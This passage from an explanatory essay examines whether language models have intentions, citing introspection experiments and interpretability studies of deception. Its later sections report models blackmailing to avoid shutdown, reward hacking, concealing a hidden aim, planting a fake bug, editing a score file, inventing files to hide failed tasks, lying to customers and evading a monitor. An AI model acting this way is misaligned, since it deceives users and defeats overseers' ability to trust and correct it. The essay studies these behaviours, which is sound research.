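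The tests covered nine commercial Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, along with versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects. Many of the others showed smaller ones, but these are weak evidence because each model's score is its largest reduction in denials across many layers and five strengths. Even if the injections did nothing, the best of so many settings would probably show some reduction by chance. Lindsey made the comparison stricter, though, by using whichever baseline had fewer denials.

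Lindsey considers two ways a model could reach its verdict. It could work out from the text what it would have said, or it could consult an "intention" it computed before the reply. Changing the earlier activations changed the verdict, so Lindsey concludes that some models do consult such states. The mechanism might be a set of attention heads that compare the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted.

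When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. One explanation was so bizarre that the model withdrew it, but another was plausible and the model asserted it confidently. Its claim to have meant the word was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The experiment thus shows, by inducing a false report, that the model's report depends on an earlier state.

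### Whether the earlier state is an intention

Here Lindsey calls a prediction of the model's next output an intention. This is weak evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense, because a one-word reply requires no steps and leaves no time for the state to filter other options. The state could easily be an executive representation. Sampling can also make it unclear whether the model meant the word it produced. Suppose a model gives "frame" a probability of 0.7 and "art" 0.3, and the software happens to draw "art". Nobody has tampered with the reply, but the earlier state favoured a different word.

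The model may also have judged the word afresh. Lindsey had asked what word the sentence brought to mind. Injecting "bread" at the sentence's tokens may have led the model to represent the sentence as related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer. The model could still repeat the sentence, so the injection left its wording intact, but the sentence's associations may have changed. Lindsey allows for a spectrum of cases between working from the raw text and consulting a finished prediction, and the experiment doesn't show where on that spectrum the model falls.

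In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tried a different intervention on the open model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote eight pairs of requests, with one request in each pair leaving the topic open and the other naming it, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". When they sampled 50 answers to each open request, the model returned to the same few topics much more often than a version without instruction tuning.

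They then gave the model an open request, started its reply with words such as "Haggis is", and had it judge whether someone had prefilled the answer. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably led to detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the keys and values stored at the open request with those from the request about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in the other request's keys and values led it to claim that someone had prefilled its answer. This happened in all eight areas for at least one timing of the swap.

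The swap could even come after the model had finished its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey infer that the model compares its answer with a stored intention only when it is about to give a verdict. But the request they swapped in names haggis. A model that finds a request to describe haggis could reasonably conclude that an answer about haggis is its own and one about pizza isn't, whatever it had intended. The verdict clearly depends on what the cache holds at the request, though that could be the topic the user asked for rather than one the model had chosen. A better test would swap in stored values from another open request, one on which the model happened to favour a different food.

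### Noticing that something is odd

Most later criticism concerns another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a "thought" might be injected into its activations and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, the model detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Attempts to repeat this on open models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with a very large model, though the test covered only two concepts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large models could detect that something had been injected but could not identify it. Their guesses tended to be concrete, positive and typical words. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025)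 points out that an injection may simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that "someone altered my activations" and "my present state is unusual" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's design. They separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often misclassified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not whether an intervention on their activations had caused it.

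The worry that injection just makes the model more likely to say yes applies less to the prefill experiment, because injecting a random word should produce the same general shift as injecting the matching one. But a version of Singh and colleagues' objection still applies. The model may have a general mechanism for judging whether a word fits the preceding text, which would help it predict any text. "Bread" doesn't fit the sentence about the painting, and the injection makes it fit better. This mechanism would help the model spot words it didn't write without representing any of its own words as meant.

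In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested longer insertions without changing any activations. They asked models to state simple preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they were placed, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most helpful prompting, it recognised 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning.

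In 28 per cent of cases with an inserted earlier reply and 25 per cent with inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 also returned to its usual preference while saying that the inserted text was its own. The question was still in the context, so the model may have formed the same preference again, although this looks a little like tracking.

A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes based its verdict on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. A reader who hadn't written the text could use all of these clues, so in realistic settings a correct verdict is little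 evidence that a model remembers what it meant.

### Anscombe and the carbon copies

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the person's reason, applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." Anscombe also held that people know their intentional actions without observation. A woman pushing up a window knows without watching her hands that she is opening it. If she is also letting in a wasp but doesn't know it, her movement is intentional under the description "opening the window" but not under the description "letting in a wasp."

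Lindsey's question to the model is close to Anscombe's, but the model seems to answer it differently. If Lindsey is right about the mechanism, the model finds a word in the conversation and checks it against an earlier state, much as a man might look in his diary to see whether he meant to be in Leeds today. The man may always be right, but he lacks the knowledge Anscombe describes, which people have in acting and don't get by examining themselves afterwards. The late swap in Llama fits this comparison, since the model made its check only when it was about to give a verdict. So even a perfect score on these tests would not establish that a model has Anscombe's kind of knowledge.

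Donald Davidson gave the standard counterexample to Anscombe's view. A man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets between the pages, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He can't see the lower pages and has no confidence that the tenth is readable. If all ten are legible, Davidson says, the man has made ten copies intentionally, even though he didn't know he was doing it.

Defenders of Anscombe can deny that the man makes ten copies intentionally if he has no idea whether he is making them. They can also say that he knows some of what he is doing, such as pressing hard on the paper. The philosopher Kieran Setiya turns this second reply into a weaker principle, that whenever people act intentionally, they believe they are doing at least one of the things they are intentionally doing.

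The example is of limited use for thinking about networks. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but he knows what he is trying to do and would say so if asked. Similarly, Bratman's absent-minded cyclist doesn't believe that he will stop at the bookshop but knows that he intends to. Both men have an intention without confidence about the result. A model with a plan it couldn't report would lack something more basic, the ability to say what it was trying to do.

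### Intention as a kind of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between theories of intention that start from intentional action, as Anscombe's does, and those that start from a mental state that explains it, as Bratman's does. Velleman and Setiya combine the interest in self-knowledge with a theory of the mental state. For Velleman, practical reasoning is a form of reasoning about what is true, and the belief it ends in is an intention. The belief that I am going to walk home differs from an ordinary forecast because it helps to make itself true. Setiya also holds that an intention is a belief that moves the person to act.

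This would explain why people seldom need evidence to know what they are going to do. A woman who decides to walk home thereby comes to believe that she will. It could also explain why intentions should be consistent, because beliefs should be. Philosophers call this approach cognitivism. According to a discussion of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cognitivists think that the norms apply to the beliefs bound up with a person's aims and not directly to the aims.

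Bratman argues against Setiya's claim in *Setiya on intention, rationality and reasons* (2009), and has long opposed Velleman's. Besides the examples of the cyclist and of foreseen but unintended side effects, he has an argument based on mistakes about one's own mind. Suppose a traveller intends to catch a flight and knows she has to arrange a taxi, but falsely believes she has already settled on taking one. Her beliefs fit together, since she expects to take a taxi and then catch her flight. But she does not intend to take a taxi, so nothing leads her to book one, and her plan lacks a necessary means. Because the fault is in her intentions, making her beliefs consistent would not fix it.

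A cognitivist can reply that her belief about the taxi isn't of the special kind that moves people to act. This reply protects the theory, but the difference between an intention and a mistaken report of one then depends on what the belief does. A model would make the equivalent mistake if it wrote that it planned to consult a weather service but had no state that would lead it to do so. On Bratman's view, the sentence alone doesn't give the model a plan, though writing it may cause the model to form one, since later passes take the sentence as input.

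### Why a report can be wrong

Language models learn from many texts in which people explain what they meant and why, so a model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour without any information about what caused it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

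In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by coming up with plausible theories, not by observing its causes. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with this account because the models detected a disturbance and then made up a plausible description of its content.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asked eleven leading models whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without an influence, was between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50. Most of the models left out suggestions that had affected the answer. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on this kind of question raised its score from 0.49 to 0.86, so the leading models' failures don't necessarily mean that language models in general can't report such influences accurately.

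A model's report of an internal state may be correct without being caused by that state, a problem that *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls causal bypassing. Suppose researchers add a vector to a model's activations to steer it towards ending a line with "rabbit", then ask which word it is planning. The vector may directly make the model answer "rabbit", whether or not it also produces a plan. If it does produce one, the answer would be correct even if the plan had no influence on it.

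### A plan that a model can't report

Suppose the used-car chatbot has a state that settles it on hiding the crash, guides its replies and rules out options that would reveal the crash. When asked whether it is hiding anything, it says no, and ordinary training or prompting doesn't change the answer. If an agent must know about an intention to have it, and the model doesn't know about this state, then the state isn't an intention, though the buyer is still deceived. If filling these roles is enough, the state is an intention, and the denial may show only that the model lacks access to it. The denial could also be a lie, which would mean the model does have access.

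Bratman's theory supports the second view of the state, although the cyclist example doesn't prove it. To play the roles Bratman describes, a plan must affect which steps the model considers. But information can reach the parts of a network that choose those steps without reaching whatever produces the model's answers about itself. Bratman's remarks about tacit intentions allow for a similar gap in people.

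Experiments have found states with this mixture of effects. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. A decoder could still read the state where the model formed its answer. Whether the model felt anything is a separate question. The model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one test, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

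A different prompt can sometimes have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied by default that anything had been injected, although its activations contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. A denial under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model has no access to its internal states.

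Neither of these injected states was a plan, but researchers could use the same approach on one. They could find a state that guides a model's choice of steps but that the model can't report, then train the model to report it. If the state kept guiding the same steps and ruling out the same options, the model would have gained knowledge of the plan without changing what the plan does. Anscombe's followers could still say that the state became an intention only when the model gained that knowledge, whereas on Bratman's account it would have been one from the start.

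## Signs of deception inside models before they deceive

Asking a model whether it is hiding something is an unreliable way to find out, so some researchers look for signs of deception in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, does this by listing words a model is ready to say but may never write. In a model that had learned to cheat, these words included "secretly" and "trick". Another study followed agents that could not complete a task and tried to predict from their activations whether they would admit it. Both studies found signs before any visible deception, but these signs need not be part of a plan to deceive.

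### Words a model is ready to say

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's activations would affect what it writes now or later. For each layer, the researchers averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

J(ℓ) = average of (change in the final layer's stream, at the same or a later position) / (small change in the stream at layer ℓ)

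This gives one table of numbers per layer. To read a model's state, the researchers multiply its activations by the table and pass the result to the model's own output stage:

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J(ℓ) × stream at layer ℓ))

Here U is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then look at the highest-scoring tokens at that point. Averaging matters because a state may make a word more likely on one prompt only because of how the model uses the state there. If the state makes the word more likely on average across a thousand texts, the model is more generally ready to output it.

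For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" was among the top words in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represents "spider" with the part that represents "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

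The researchers call the part of the activations that a few such words can describe the J-space. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. They argue that it works like a global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain is a small store of information that many specialised processes can read. They find five properties of such a workspace in it:

1. Report. The words in it determine what the model says it is thinking of.
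2. Control. Telling the model to think of something tends to put the corresponding word there.
3. Reasoning. It contains unwritten intermediate steps, such as "spider".
4. Flexible use. Different tasks can draw on the same word. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.
5. Selectivity. Routine processing does not depend on it. After an exchange of "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo as an author in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

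Global workspace theory concerns the information that people can reason with and report. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the findings mean for consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, think the model meets one of their criteria for machine consciousness because information in the J-space is available to the rest of the network. Four other commentators, who work on the moral status of AI systems, remain highly uncertain whether such a model has felt experience. The roles Bratman assigns to intentions do not require felt experience.

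A workspace would be a natural place for a plan, because a plan has to be available whenever the model chooses means or compares options. The researchers found a planned rhyme there. After a line about a soldier marching into the night, "fight" was a top word in the workspace at the start of the next line, which Sonnet 4.5 ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reports in the same external commentary that several of the paper's findings held up in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The rhyme result did not, though he thinks an experimental error or the weaker model could explain that.

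### Models that had learned to cheat or to please

The model with "secretly" among its top words came from earlier research on reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the intended task. Its developers first trained it on artificial documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by trial and error on these tasks, and it learned to cheat on many of them. It also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. Later safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

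The Anthropic researchers tested versions of the model from each of these stages, and one that had gone through none of them, on 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function that checks credit-card numbers. They started the reply with "I" and applied the lens at that word. In the version without the special training, the top words included "code" and "request". In the others, they included "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "hidden".

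These words could belong to a plan to slip something harmful into the function, or reading about dishonest programmers may have been enough to link them with programming. They were already common in the version that had only read the documents, before the model learned to cheat by trial and error. The researchers also chose requests on which the model showed no visible sign of anything wrong. If it wrote an honest function with "secretly" among its top words, the state behind that word didn't control what it did. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this case, arguing that such broad misbehaviour is probably easy to detect anyway.

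The researchers also tested a model with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It had learned to exploit these biases and to conceal this. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among its top 25 words. Neither word was ever in the top 25 for a comparison model without this training.

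The two words appeared most often when a request touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. But they also appeared when the user asked "What is 17 times 23?", where the model had nothing to gain from a bias, so they are unlikely to have been part of a plan for that reply. They might reflect a general policy of pleasing reward models, or training might have left the concepts it covered permanently active. Nanda considers the result very impressive as a way of generating hypotheses, because human investigators had needed a long time to discover the model's aim, but also raises the second possibility.

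### What ablation changed

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the messages, its top words included "leverage" and "scandal", and later "survival" and "shutdown". The top words also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as a test. In an ablation experiment, the researchers ran the scenario 180 times with and without the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words.

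They also removed words from versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. They had trained one version to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Nobody interrupted it during the tests, yet it behaved more honestly than before this training, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often among its top words. In one test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent had found none and planted one itself. In the other, it played a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive. Haiku's scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for clear deception.

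| Model and test | Words removed | Result before removal | Result after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, email scenario | Words about tests and fiction | Attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs | Attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs |
| Ordinary Haiku 4.5, planted bug | Words about ethics and reflection | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Haiku 4.5 with reflection training, planted bug | Words about ethics and reflection | 0.07 | 0.22 |
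| Ordinary Haiku 4.5, hidden instruction | Words about ethics and reflection | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 4.5 with reflection training, hidden instruction | Words about ethics and reflection | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Before the ablation, "leverage" was among Sonnet 4.5's top words, but the model never attempted blackmail. It had represented an opportunity without settling on taking it. Ablating the words about tests removed one source of restraint, and the model still did not attempt blackmail in 167 of 180 runs.

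Even this effect may be partly indirect. The model reasoned in writing before it acted, and it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs before the ablation and 3 per cent after it. Nanda points out that a model that can't easily write "test" will reason differently afterwards, regardless of what it has recognised. But some runs before the ablation also never mentioned a test, and none of those led to blackmail either, so Nanda still expects some real effect.

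The Haiku results are stronger evidence that the J-space affects honesty. But the removed words had supported honest conduct, so the increase in deception after their removal doesn't show how the model arrives at a deception or whether it plans one.

### Whether a list of words can be a plan

A plan to deceive connects a planner, a victim and a false belief, but the lens produces only a list of words. The researchers note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Similarly, a list of words about deception doesn't show who is deceiving whom. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the lens's top words included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", but they described what the auditor had done.

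A suspicious word can also have an innocent source. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one. "Hiding" was among its top words before the wrong answer arrived, when the model had nothing to hide. The researchers trace the word to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private. If a lens could be applied to Marta and Owen, "lost", "manager" and "hidden" might well appear in both.

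Two other audits of Opus 4.6 show something closer to a plan. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a large program, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was a top word at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" was a top word at the verb "add", before anything in the model's own text suggested deception. "Fake" remained prominent while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and honestly trying again to find one, so it had probably not settled on either yet.

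In the other audit, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" was a top word as it typed the false values. "Realistic" was also a top word in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The researchers take this as a likely sign that the model wanted the data to look plausible. This resembles Marta's choice of a screenshot showing only complete records, since false figures need to look real only if somebody is going to believe them. But a programmer who invents sample data for a demonstration also wants it to look realistic. An experimenter would have to remove "realistic" and see whether the model still took care over the numbers.

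A lack of suspicious words is not good evidence of honesty either. The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The researchers also found that models use some information without putting it into the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of even length, it broke the lines in the right places with no number among the lens's top words. Numbers appeared there only when the task required them, such as when the researchers asked how long a line was. A model that had practised a deception often enough might carry it out just as automatically.

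Deception of this kind might not involve much planning, though. When the researchers removed the ten strongest words at every position across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentences, but its success on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Working out how to keep someone misled in an unfamiliar situation probably requires the same kind of flexible reasoning. This gives some reason to expect a plan in Bratman's sense to pass through the J-space, even if a deceptive habit would not. The researchers do not claim that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

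### Agents that hide a failed task

The Anthropic researchers found words in models but seldom tested whether these predicted what the models went on to do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from behaviour in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave the open model Qwen3-14B tasks in which something essential was missing or broken, such as a tool that didn't work or a file the agent had to download that didn't exist. The agent could report the problem or cover it up by guessing or making up the file. Nobody had told it to deceive or given it an incentive to.

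The researchers used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them honest and half deceptive in each set. In every run they identified the decisive step, the first one at which the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome. Creating an invented file would count, and so would admitting that a tool had failed. Their detector used only activations from earlier steps. It averaged them over the tokens the agent had written in each step, then over the steps, and compared the result with known examples:

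deception score = distance from the honest examples − distance from the deceptive examples

The detector reached an AUROC of 89.4 per cent with all the steps before the decisive one, where guessing would give 50. When Li and colleagues left out the last seven of these steps, a detector trained on the rest reached 90.4 per cent. The second figure probably comes from a smaller set of long runs, because only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have any left after this cut. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the signal was stronger earlier.

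They also applied the same detectors to the beginning of each run, adding one step at a time. The average AUROC was 51.2 per cent from the first step alone, hardly better than guessing, and rose to 80.0 per cent after ten steps. With an eleventh step, most of the detectors fell back to near chance. If the detectors had only learned to recognise the tasks on which the agent usually deceives, they would presumably have done better from the first step. The low initial score also doesn't support the idea that the agent intended from the beginning to hide any failure. But the detectors had learned from later stages, so they could have missed an early intention that looked different in the activations.

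The detector uses activations averaged over text that the agent has already written, often over many steps. It therefore does not detect a plan within one forward pass, whereas other researchers read decisions from a model before it had written any reasoning. By the tenth step, the transcripts may already differ. One agent may have tried three other ways to download the file, while another has started to draft a summary without it. A person who read both transcripts might guess which agent was going to make something up. Measuring how much the activations add would require comparing the detector with a classifier given only the transcripts.

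Li and colleagues then steered the runs that their detector flagged as the agent continued, using the average difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer. Of the 264 flagged runs, 216 would otherwise have been deceptive, and 121 of these (56 per cent) became honest. Another seven produced no valid result. Across the whole test set, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50 to 27 per cent.

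The steering also made 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest deceptive, which should not have happened if the added vector simply cancelled an intention to deceive. Some of its effect may come from disturbing a long chain of steps in which small changes can grow. The steering continued while the agent wrote, so it may also have made each later sentence more candid without removing anything the agent had settled earlier. Li and colleagues warn that their labels describe behaviour, and that the signals they found are not direct evidence of an intent to deceive.

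### Reflexes, roles and beliefs

To infer intent from behaviour, researchers would need examples of deception whose purpose they could be sure of. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough of these. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. This is close to a plan whose chosen means is a false belief.

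Much deception in nature is simpler. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. But a poker player who bluffs bets because of what he expects the other player to conclude, and would bet differently if he expected another conclusion.

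Qwen3-14B could be like the dog. If its training rewarded answers that looked complete, it may have learned to fill gaps with inventions, regardless of what the user would think of them. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. It could have worked out how to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

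Role-play is another difficulty, because a model may be writing a liar's dialogue as an author would, without intending to deceive anyone. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a guard of secret documents who has a breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often named AI safety researchers. The blackmail scenario is open to the same doubt, since "fictional" was among the model's top words. The failed tasks are less open to it, because the agent had ordinary work to do and no dishonest character to play.

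A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, it was mistaken about its identity and not lying. With less plausible characters, telling the model to stop role-playing was usually enough to restore its original identity. An experimenter therefore can't assume that what a model said in one context is what it believes in another.

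We generally explain what someone does by what they want and what they believe, and if we know two of these three things, we can often work out the third. With animals, we can usually guess the wants, such as food or safety, and infer the beliefs from what they do. With a language model, we may know neither the wants nor the beliefs. A model's words are also hard to check against its actions in conversation, because its words are its only actions there. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to judge, since they do things that can contradict what they say. For example, an agent may create a file and then report having downloaded it, though it could still have acted from habit.

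*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes tests in which 18 models act as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not pay what they owe. Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The results include only conversations where the model answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain a false denial. In one condition the model has a business incentive but no instruction to lie, and in another it has explicit instructions to deny the claim.

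The researchers also applied the Jacobian lens to two open models in 16 simpler scenarios. To measure whether information about the customer's entitlement was available, they subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". At the customer's question, this measure was about the same whether the instructions called for honesty or for a denial, but just before the models answered, it was lower under the instruction to deny. Before Qwen3.5-27B replied, the measure also distinguished customers with a valid claim from those without one.

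The researchers decline to describe this as a model that knows the truth and then suppresses it, and they say that the measure is not a direct reading of belief or intention. Their caution seems right, since the lens detects what a model is ready to output, and a model instructed to deny a claim is preparing to output a denial.

### Means, revealing options and doubt

The tests that separate the two bombers concern aims, and researchers can apply them without first settling every question about belief. Qwen3-14B may have made up a file so that the user would believe the task was done, or only so that it had a file to deliver. In the second case the user's false belief would be a side effect, as it was for Owen. Li and colleagues' labels cover both cases. An experimenter could separate them by offering the agent a template that marks the file as a placeholder. An agent that only needed something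 to deliver would have no reason to avoid the template, but one that needed the user to believe the task was done would have to avoid it.

Neither of the two main studies tested whether a model drops options that would reveal the truth. Smith and colleagues describe a model that clearly did not drop such options. A user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer alone would look like deception, but a model that intended the user to believe it would have left out the explanation.

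The customer-service tests offer some indirect evidence on the same point. In about a third of the conversations where an agent lied under the business incentive alone, it also disclosed what the company owed. An agent with a settled plan to keep the customer uninformed should have ruled out disclosure. However, some of these lies were about other matters, such as invented fees, and the agent may have disclosed the truth only after the customer had found it.

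Smith and colleagues' dog example also suggests testing whether a deceiver adjusts to doubt. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. In the customer-service tests, simulated customers began with high, medium or low trust in the agent, and those with less trust checked its claims more often. Under the business incentive alone, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations at every level of trust, even though wary customers were more likely to catch them. Among the 11 models that lied most, wary customers caught 72 per cent of the lies and trusting customers caught 32 per cent.

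This looks more like habit than strategy by the standard of the dog, but the evidence is weak. The agents could only infer the customers' level of trust from what the customers wrote, perhaps after the first lie. A strategic liar might also respond to doubt by telling a better story instead of lying less, as Marta did when she claimed that Mrs Hale's record was under a misspelt name. To detect this, researchers would have to track the lies through the conversation and check whether each new explanation was designed to protect the previous one. They could then steer the agent briefly, just before a customer objects. If a plan was guiding the agent, removing it then should stop the agent from defending its earlier lie.

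## How the cases compare with Bratman's standard

The table compares eight cases with the six roles. Each row covers an internal state that researchers have linked to a later word, move or decision. "Shown" means experiments support the role and no simpler explanation fits the results equally well. "Partly shown" means the evidence is weak, mixed or confined to some models. "Failed" means the results, or the way the network works, count against the role. "Untested" means no experiment so far could have shown whether the state plays the role.

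| Case | Settling | Control | Stability | Means and ends | Filtering | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Untested | Shown | Untested | Partly shown | Untested | Untested |
| Articles and rhymes in open-weight models | Untested | Shown | Untested | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Later chess moves in Leela | Failed | Failed | Failed | Partly shown | Failed | Failed |
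| Routes in the Sokoban agent | Shown | Shown | Untested | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Secret words a model has not written down | Failed | Failed | Failed | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| Choices read before the written reasoning | Partly shown | Partly shown | Untested | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| Words a model accepts as its own | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
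| Signs of deception | Untested | Partly shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Control has the best support because steering and ablation test it directly. Testing stability would require changing the reasons for a choice after the system has made it, which nobody has yet done with any of these networks.

In five of the eight cases, experiments have not shown settling, stability or filtering, even partly. This gap matters because these three features do most to distinguish an intention from an executive representation, like the one that guides an arm towards a window. Such a representation also controls conduct and shapes the steps on the way.

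Leela and the Hangman hosts fail for much the same reason. Neither carries anything from one turn to the next that the board or the text doesn't already determine. The Sokoban agent carries something over, which partly explains why its row is the strongest. It is also much easier to study than a language model, since researchers can draw its routes on a grid and know which ones work. Some of the untested entries for language models may therefore reflect the difficulty of the experiments more than any lack in the models.

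Early choices fail to filter out options, but this failure is milder than the others. The evidence comes from refusals, where models kept arguing both sides after the outcome was practically fixed. The models might have excluded an option in their activations while still discussing it in writing.

One row is empty because *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model can consult an earlier state when judging its own words, an ability that isn't on Bratman's list.

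### Williams's five properties

Iwan Williams made a similar comparison in the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, using five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. Williams explained them to the AITEC Philosophy Podcast:

1. Directive function. An intention is supposed to change the world to match it, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should give up the belief on finding the fridge empty. Someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some.
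2. Distance in time. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties.
3. Abstraction. A dancer can intend an exact movement, while someone looking for work may intend only to find a well-paid job.
4. Commitment. An intention selects one option, normally fits with the person's other intentions, and resists reconsideration.
5. Planning. An intention prompts further intentions about means and rules out conflicting ones.

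Commitment covers settling, control and stability, and planning covers means-end reasoning and filtering. Tracking has no separate place on Williams's list.

Williams compared two kinds of state with this list. One was the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote a particular output, such as "rabbit". The other was function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by studying how models pick up a task from examples. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down", although nobody has told it to produce opposites. As Friedman and Duede explain, the researchers looked for the attention heads that mattered most to the task, averaged the output of each, and added the averages together:

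function vector for a task = sum, over the chosen heads, of each head's average output on examples of the task

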